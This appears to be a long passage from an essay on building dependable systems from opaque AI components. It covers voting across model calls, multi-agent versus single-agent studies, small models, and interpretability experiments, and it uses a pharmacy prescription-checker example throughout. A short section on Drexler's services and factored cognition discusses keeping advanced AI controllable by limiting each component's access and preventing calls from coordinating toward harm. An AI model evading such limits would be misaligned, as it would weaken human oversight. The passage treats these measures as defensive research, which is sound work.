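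Voting works far less well when each call makes many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of calls would get all of 100 moves right, and two calls agree only if they match on every move. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

For the full puzzle, MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three. The model's error rate on answers of ordinary length was around 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the same formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. MAKER also discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model kept going over the same position. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

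### How much of the plan the model received

Every prompt gave the complete method for solving the puzzle, the previous move, and the position of every disk. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was. The model didn't have to plan, only to apply this rule once and write down the new position.

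A few lines of ordinary code can apply the same rule a million times without a mistake. The puzzle also meets all of Gowda's conditions, since the disks have numbers, anyone can list them, and every move is either legal or illegal. A builder who preferred the best-understood component would use code here, not a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code could solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan over a very long task, and because the right answer to every step is known.

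MAKER therefore shows that voting can make an opaque component extremely reliable on steps that people have already defined completely. Whether this carries over to tasks that need a language model, such as working through a long legal file, depends on whether somebody can divide them into equally small steps. Meyerson and colleagues leave that question open. In a preliminary experiment, they had models decide how to break up multiplication problems. With enough voting, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Deciding how to break up a problem is closer to real planning, although a calculator would also solve all of these problems.

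### Steps that voting can't fix

The 99% in the table holds only if errors in repeated calls on the same step are independent. Voting then removes nearly all of them. But if the model gets a particular step wrong more often than right, voting makes an error on that step more likely. A step with a 40% chance of success in one call has a 23% chance when the winning answer must lead by three votes, and less than a 2% chance when it must lead by ten.

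One such step is enough to ruin a long task, and tests are likely to miss it. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. That is encouraging, but if there had been ten steps in the million that it usually got wrong, the sample would have had only a 9% chance of including any of them.

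In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like these in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In it, n red pieces and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty square between them, and the player must swap the two groups. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle takes. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, each call made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes.

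OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12, and none with 13. GPT-5.2's results were harder to predict. It solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces a side and in 96% of runs with 16, but in none with 15. An engineer who had tested only 14 and 16 would have expected 15 to work.

Most of the errors came from copying. When a move created a long row of pieces of the same colour, o4-mini tended to omit a piece and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In the Hanoi puzzle every disk has its own number, which makes these errors less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces but didn't test this.

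Ordinary code could catch many of these errors too, because a board with a piece missing or added has the wrong length. MAKER uses a check like this, rejecting any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Suppose a model leaves out a piece in 70% of its answers, gives the right board in 25%, and makes one other error in the remaining 5%. If a board needs a lead of three votes to win, the right board would win only about 4% of the time. If code first discarded every board of the wrong length, the right board would win 99% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé left such filtering out of their voting system, so these figures are only calculations. A builder could write this filter knowing how the model tends to fail, without understanding the model itself.

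Their remedy gives each call more of the task. If independent answers disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The system discards predictions that conflict with moves already made and votes on the rest. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs and GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time, though both used about five times as many tokens as with simple voting. The smallest possible steps were therefore not the most reliable, but some splitting did help, since solving the whole puzzle in a single answer generally worked less well than making one call per move.

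The method starts only when answers disagree. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer throughout the initial vote, so Pushkin and Abbé had to increase that vote to 70 answers per step. On a task where nobody knows the right answer, nobody could tell from a unanimous vote whether the answer was right.

### An older idea in AI safety

People who worry about very capable AI proposed building it from limited parts well before these experiments. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI development to produce a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translation. He thought these services could together do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, while people kept control of the aims. He objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals.

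Drexler thought deep-learning methods might remain opaque, but argued that people could control a service without understanding its inner workings, by limiting the information and resources it receives. He also accepted end-to-end training within a service, provided that broad abilities came from combining focused ones. He said the approach would reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but not solve it, and called for more research on how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

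The services he described were focused, but builders now often use one general-purpose language model in every role and change only the prompt. Each component then has a narrow task but broad abilities, so the surrounding software must enforce the limits, for example by denying the model access to anything its step doesn't need. Meyerson and colleagues make the same argument for very small steps. They suggest, but haven't tested, that limiting each call's view and purpose makes it easier to audit and makes it harder for calls to work together towards something harmful.

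The non-profit research group Ought developed a related idea called factored cognition, which it described in 2018. The aim was to divide a hard question into small ones that a person or a model could answer with little context, and then combine the answers. A supervisor could check each step of the reasoning even if the whole problem was too big to judge.

Ought tried this with language models in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), using questions about scientific papers. The developers designed most of the steps themselves, examined what the model did at each one, and revised the steps that failed. They always had the correct answer to compare with, so the experiments tested a way of improving a system during development. They didn't test the situation that made the idea attractive for safety, in which nobody can check the final answer directly.

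*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) offers some evidence for a different benefit, which is that splitting a question into parts makes a model's reasoning more faithful. Reasoning is faithful if the model's answer depends on what it wrote. More faithful reasoning is more useful to a supervisor, though it may still not fully explain the answer.

### Readable messages between opaque models

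In a system like MAKER, people can read everything that passes from one call to the next. If the final position is wrong, they can go through the moves and find the first mistake. This works because every move has one right answer. In systems where agents exchange free text, even experts struggle to agree on which step caused a failure.

But no one can predict from the messages how the next call will behave. One step of the Hanoi run needed 18 votes when most needed three. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that the researchers published, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14. The mistake is plain in its written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't explain why the model kept misreading this position when it had read so many similar ones correctly. Meyerson and colleagues saw "no apparent reason" why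 a few steps were so much harder than the others.

An engineer who finds a bad rule in a grammar can delete it and list the inputs it affected. If a model misreads one position, the engineer can add a check, change the prompt or retrain the model, but still can't say which other positions it will misread. A readable record of calls therefore can't raise c, the probability of having no fault, above zero for a model known to make errors.

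Splitting the work can still justify more confidence if the model calls are surrounded by parts that people understand. MAKER's voting rule is a few lines of code, as is its check on the disks. If engineers know that errors are independent, they can calculate how reliable the combination is, much as they do for memory chips that correct their own errors. But it is hard to show that errors are independent, and the results for GPT-5.2 show that an assumption based on similar tests can fail badly.

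### When several agents do worse than one

Builders also split work among agents with different roles, such as a planner and a critic. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, giving each the same tools and roughly the same amount of computation. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied very widely.

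Splitting the work helped most in financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study company filings while another read the news, and neither needed the other's results. Splitting the work hurt most in planning in the game Minecraft, where every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and moving the materials. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents and used its budget on messages between them. The job needed only one agent, since the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory.

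Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results, and adding a coordinator also reduced performance on a set of command-line tasks where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time. The strongest models they tested date from 2025. If the threshold holds, newer models should benefit from extra agents on fewer of these tasks, because they more often succeed alone.

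The study also reports that teams without a coordinator amplify errors by a factor of 17, compared with a factor of four for teams that have one. Those figures are estimates from the text of the agents' logs. A simpler measure, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Many reported successes of multi-agent teams can be explained by the extra computing power that several agents use. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, for example, single runs were right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The gain came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it. Across the nine studies, teams scored about four percentage points lower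 than single models that could also sample several answers or use a comparable budget.

A simple model in *PACE* shows how discussion can hurt. Let a be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads one that is right. Average accuracy falls whenever it starts above

a / (a + b)

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the dividing line is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, but agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely. Still, it fits the finding that teams help least where a single agent is already good.

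Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reached a similar result for questions that require several facts in sequence. With the same number of thinking tokens, one agent did at least as well as several. They explain that a message between agents can lose information but can't add any, which is the same inequality that applies to hand-chosen interfaces. This explanation assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context, so they expect teams to become competitive when a single agent loses track of a long context. MAKER depends on that weakness, since each of its calls sees only the current position and not the thousands of moves before it.

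*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. When the team and the single agent had the same total number of calls, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing power, both scored 73.9%.

Builders have a better reason to make agents communicate when the agents hold different information, because no single agent can then answer alone. The agents still have to share the right facts and use them properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a four-option task that split the evidence among the agents, and debate between them did worse than random guessing.

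Together, these studies are evidence against adding agents just because a task is difficult. They provide much less evidence about giving part of a task to code, because nearly every agent in them is a language model.

### The argument for small models

If each call handles an easy task, a large model may be unnecessary. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most requests inside an agent system are fairly simple and that small models should handle them. This is a position offered for debate, not an experimental result. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for long documents, multi-step reasoning, and judgements that affect safety.

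Gowda's results support part of this argument, because a model with half a billion parameters came within five points of the best one once code handled the harder sub-tasks. Meyerson and colleagues found that some small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced ones. They chose GPT-4.1 mini over a model with a lower error rate because a few extra votes cost less than a more expensive model. Both experiments used steps with clear right answers, and they don't show that small models can handle the harder requests that remain.

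Builders who run a small open model on their own machines also control when it changes, because their stored copy stays the same until they replace it. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before Kim and colleagues had finished, so they ran their last two sets of tasks without it. A company that had tested a system built around that model would have had to choose another and test again.

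Small language models are still not interpretable. Nobody can follow half a billion parameters by hand, and Gowda couldn't explain some of his own results. When the models received only the scene and the request, the 1.5-billion-parameter model found the right parts in 42% of cases, while Fable 5.1 managed 18%. A smaller model may have fewer unwanted abilities to rule out, but its builder has to test it to find out. Under the survey's exception for safety, the most serious decisions would also go to the largest and most opaque models, unless the builder can turn those decisions into rules.

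### What would settle the question

A useful test would need a task that code can't do alone but whose answers people can check afterwards. Checking suppliers' invoices against their contracts would be suitable. Code can add up the amounts and compare prices, but somebody or something has to interpret clauses such as "reasonable travel costs". Researchers could compare five versions:

- a strong model that handles each invoice in one call
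- the same model, with a vote among several independent answers
- the strong model, with code for the arithmetic and price comparisons
- a small model with the same code
- a chain of many small calls, with a vote at every step

Each version would have the same budget per invoice. The builders would have to finish their code and prompts before the test invoices arrived, so that they couldn't write rules to fit them. The main result would be how many incorrect invoices each version approves, alongside how many it sends to a person. The researchers would need about 2,300 incorrect invoices for each version to tell a 1% rate of wrong approvals from a 2% rate.

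Whenever a version got a step wrong, the researchers would repeat that call 50 times. If most of the repeats were right, more voting would fix the error, as it did in the Hanoi puzzle. If most were wrong in the same way, as in Checkers Jumping, the builder would need a check in code, a different model or a step that gives the model more of the contract. The share of errors of each kind would show how far MAKER's formula applies outside puzzles.

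The researchers should also record how long people spent dividing the task, writing the code and keeping the lists of suppliers and prices correct. Meyerson and colleagues assumed the division into steps, and Gowda's method replaces training with this kind of work. If the small model with code approved no more wrong invoices than the strong model alone, the researchers could use the hours to judge whether the saving on the model was worth the extra work.

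## Do people understand the components they call transparent?

A builder who picks the component they understand best can be wrong about how well they understand it. The pharmacy's grammar is transparent because anyone can read its rules, but its builder may still be unable to predict what it will do with a new slip. Experiments have tested how much seeing a model's workings helps people make such predictions.

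### The apartment-price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the weight on each input, while others saw only the prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so nearly all differences in people's behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

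In the first experiment, people practised on 10 apartments and then worked through 12 new ones. For each new one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model followed theirs. They would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate on its own than the people using it.

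The team also expected the presentation to affect how well people corrected the model's mistakes, but didn't predict whether it would help or hurt. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see its weights corrected this less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What the team changed | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the overpricing? |
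|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Judging from the paper's test statistics, the harm was fairly small, between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. The advantage in predicting the two-input model was large, about 0.9 standard deviations.

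In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights of the eight-input model were worse at guessing its output than the other three groups, including those who saw no weights. The team hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same both times. The model easily meets Lipton's strictest standard of transparency, since anyone can work through eight multiplications and a sum on paper, but the participants were presumably estimating by eye.

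### Why people missed the mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment. People who saw no weights were more likely to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. They wrongly assumed the model would allow for it, so they guessed its prediction would be lower than it was. They may have stayed close to that low guess when they estimated the price, which would explain why they judged the apartment better even though they understood the model less well.

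The last two experiments fit this explanation. The harm disappeared when people had studied the apartments before seeing the model, and again when a message pointed out the unusual layout. The third experiment is weaker support because the practice was also shorter and people no longer had to guess the model's output.

While preparing that experiment, the team noticed that people who could see the two-input model's weights began to price new apartments much as the model would, before seeing its prediction. They had probably picked up the weights from earlier examples. This shows they had learned how the model worked, but it also made them less useful as an independent check on it.

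The pharmacy could apply these results by having pharmacists read an unusual slip before they see the checker's verdict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they didn't test this.

### From users to builders

A builder has far more time than the participants had, and can run the component on any input and change it to see what happens. The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the team warns that data scientists or experts might behave differently.

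The team's work is an example of a builder using transparency well. They read the model's weights to find apartments it would overprice, and saw that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. For the fourth experiment they invented a one-bedroom apartment of 350 square feet with three bathrooms. The model valued floor area at $1,000 per square foot, and it added three times as much for the bathrooms as for the entire floor area. The team says this kind of analysis would have been harder with an opaque model. The weights distracted participants, who were judging one apartment at a time, but helped the researchers look for a kind of apartment the model would overprice. This is a single case, and the team didn't measure how long the search would have taken without the weights.

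The finding that people can predict what a component will do without noticing that it is wrong probably does apply to builders. The pharmacy's builder can correctly predict that the grammar's divide-by-ten rule will turn a Velorin dose of 2.5 mg into 0.25 mg. To see that this is a mistake, they have to look at the slip and work out what the doctor ordered. The mistake in Anderson's cooling code shows that experience doesn't prevent such errors.

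Builders who have an AI system write a component have even less reason to assume that they understand it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites several recent experiments on what people learn while working with AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that a structured AI tutor improved learning. Buçinca and colleagues (2026) designed decision support to improve both people's decisions and their learning, but learning improved less consistently. These experiments show that a good result is poor evidence that the person who obtained it learned anything, but they used particular groups and tasks, so they don't show that AI help generally damages understanding.

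Asking the AI to explain its code isn't enough to establish that a builder understands it. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that the explanation may not describe what produced the code, and that AI systems write just as fluently when they have no sound basis for what they write. A builder can still use the explanation to decide what to test.

### Understanding for a purpose

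Zhu, Lu and Ding argue that anyone who calls a system understood must say who understands it, which part they understand, and for what purpose. For the prescription checker, a pharmacist needs to know which doses the limit check will stop. The engineer who maintains the grammar needs to know which phrases it accepts and what happens if somebody adds one. Either can know enough to do their own job but not the other's.

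How much understanding is enough depends on the person, but whether an explanation is true does not, so a false explanation can still satisfy someone. Zhu, Lu and Ding conclude that neither confidence nor a feeling of clarity demonstrates understanding. The apartment experiments give this some support. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the opaque eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence didn't appear in the second experiment.

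Zhu, Lu and Ding therefore want builders to write down what a person must be able to do, which tools they may use, who will assess them, and what should trigger a new assessment. The pharmacy's engineer, for example, could be required to predict how a new dosing phrase would affect stored slips by reading the code, without running it. A senior colleague could assess this again after every change to the grammar.

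### A simpler model beside the complex one

If a task needs a model too complex for its users to follow, Zhu, Lu and Ding suggest keeping that model in production and giving people a second, simpler model to study. The builder states which inputs the simpler model covers, decides how much the two models may disagree, and measures how much they do. The measurement must cover unusual cases and separate groups of inputs, and the builder must tell users where the simpler model's explanation is unreliable. After any change to the production model, the builder has to compare the two again.

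Suppose the pharmacy uses the neural network that recognises misspelt drug names. The builder explains the network with a simple rule: choose the drug on the list whose name needs the fewest letters changed. The builder then compares the network's choices with the rule's on 10,000 slips.

| Spelling of the drug name | Slips | Network and rule agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,700 | 9,700 (100%) |
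| Wrong | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| All slips | 10,000 | 9,910 (99.1%) |

The high overall figure includes correctly spelt names, which a lookup table could have handled. The network is needed for the misspelt names, and the rule wrongly explains the network's choice for three in ten of those. The builder could honestly offer the rule as an explanation only for correct spellings.

Rudin objects that the simple model could replace the complex one where they agree and misleads people where they don't. This objection suggests a better design here, in which a lookup handles the 9,700 correct names and the network processes only the rest. Zhu, Lu and Ding accept part of the objection, since they prefer an interpretable production model whenever one can do the task well enough and give people the understanding they need.

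Even with perfect agreement, the network could be using a different method from the rule, as with the imitation of COMPAS. For instance, if it relies on how often each drug appeared in its training data, its answers could differ from the rule's when the pharmacy adds a new drug.

Commercial and open-source tools already build explanatory models of this kind. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around a single prediction, and Microsoft's MimicExplainer trains one to imitate a whole model. Zhu, Lu and Ding propose a fuller arrangement, with a stated domain and repeated comparisons, but they examined it only by reasoning through two imagined projects. They didn't measure whether it helped anyone understand more.

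### Whether large networks could become understandable

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that neural networks, which this section has so far treated as models that people can't follow, are much more readable than most researchers believe. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. A neuron is a unit that computes a number from its inputs, and this one responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers took this as evidence that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its output in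 the opposite direction.

He explains many other puzzling neurons as concepts that branched out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also checked neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counted the positive and negative directions of a neuron's output separately and called each a pole. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

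With a sample of that size, chance could shift the 70% by only about four points either way. A bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines this too loosely and several of his examples still mix unrelated concepts. thezvi also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't a like-for-like comparison.

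Simple labels have disappointed researchers before. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an earlier method that labelled combinations of neurons. A combination that seemed to represent God could turn out, on closer inspection, to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

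A person who looks hard enough may find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. Researchers could test Cammarata's labels by giving people only the label and asking them to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. Repeating the test on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would show how often people find convincing themes that did not come from training.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model results preliminary. The technical paper with the details has not appeared yet. He also suggests that reading neurons directly may be most of what researchers need to understand a network, but he calls this idea "highly speculative."

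Even if the labels are accurate, a builder would need more than labels to claim to understand a network. If 2–4% of poles have no explanation, that leaves 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained in every million. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, because its effect depends on which others are active at the same time. Nobody could rebuild a neuron from the label "detects V shapes", which is the test that Gauderis and colleagues set, because the label omits how strongly the neuron responds and what the rest of the network does with its output.

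The results could still help the pharmacy with its recogniser. If the recogniser's builder found a neuron that responds to decimal points, they could check whether it fails to activate on the Velorin slips where the recogniser misses the decimal point. That might explain the error and help the builder choose examples to add to the training data. But it wouldn't raise c, the probability of having no fault, for a component that already misreads some slips.

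Cammarata also says that larger networks have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. His figures of 90% for Qwen3-32B and 70% for the smaller GPT-2 XL are consistent with this, although the models also differ in age and design. If he is right, a builder who has to use a neural network and chooses a small one because it seems easier to understand may find it harder to understand than a larger one.

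### How builders can test their own understanding

Until a network meets the same standard as a simpler component, builders need a way to compare how well they understand each. They can run the following checks on every candidate instead of relying on a general impression. No study shows what score is good enough, so they should set a higher pass mark when a wrong prediction could cause more harm.

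**The builder predicts the output on unseen cases.** A colleague picks 100 slips that the builder hasn't seen. Before running anything, the builder writes down the correct dose for each slip and what the grammar will return. Recording the correct dose matters because a person can predict a component's output accurately and still overlook its mistakes, as in the apartment experiments.

The builder should compare the score with a simple guess. If the grammar finds a dose on 90 of the 100 slips, someone who knows nothing about it can predict whether it will find one with 90% accuracy, by always saying yes. Let a be the builder's accuracy and b the accuracy of this guess. The builder's share of the possible improvement is

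(a − b) / (1 − b)

A builder who is right 96% of the time scores 0.6. Even a builder who predicts all 100 randomly chosen slips correctly could still be wrong on up to about 3% of similar slips, at 95% confidence. The colleague should therefore add a separate set of deliberately odd slips.

**Predicting the effect of a change.** Before installing the better recogniser, the builder lists which of last month's slips they expect to get a different result, then runs the old and new versions on all of that month's slips. Suppose the builder lists 30 slips and 40 change, including 28 of those listed. The 12 unexpected changes need the closest attention, because without this check the builder would have released the new version without looking at them. The check would have exposed the Velorin error.

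Zhu, Lu and Ding recommend a similar check before the next design decision that depends on somebody's understanding. They want the check tied to a particular version of the system, and don't think a quiz is enough.

One test is whether the builder can name the inputs that will break the grammar. The builder spends an hour reading it and writing slips that should make it fail. A colleague gets the same hour and can run the grammar but not read it. If the colleague finds as many kinds of failure, reading the rules hasn't helped the builder with this task. Later, the pharmacy can count how many of the real failures were of a kind the builder listed.

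**The checks can be repeated after a handover.** A colleague takes over the grammar with the code and notes but no help from the builder, and makes the same three sets of predictions. If the builder passes and the colleague fails, some of the necessary knowledge exists only in the builder's memory. For example, the notes may not mention that the Velorin rule corrects a fault in the old recogniser, so the colleague can read the rule without realising that it becomes dangerous when the recogniser is replaced.

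Zhu, Lu and Ding propose testing handovers because a new team can receive documents without understanding them. In a larger system, the team should also be able to find the right specialist for a problem and name the open questions.

The builder then records what the checks covered. Dykstra argues that partial understanding is acceptable if people state its limits and assumptions, link it to evidence that others can inspect, list what remains unknown, name someone responsible and keep the record up to date. The understanding must also help people decide when to step in. For the grammar, one entry could read: "Tested on typed and handwritten slips from this pharmacy; assumes that the recogniser drops the decimal point in Velorin doses; not tested on doses in millilitres." Whoever installs the new recogniser would then know that the assumption about the decimal point is about to become false.
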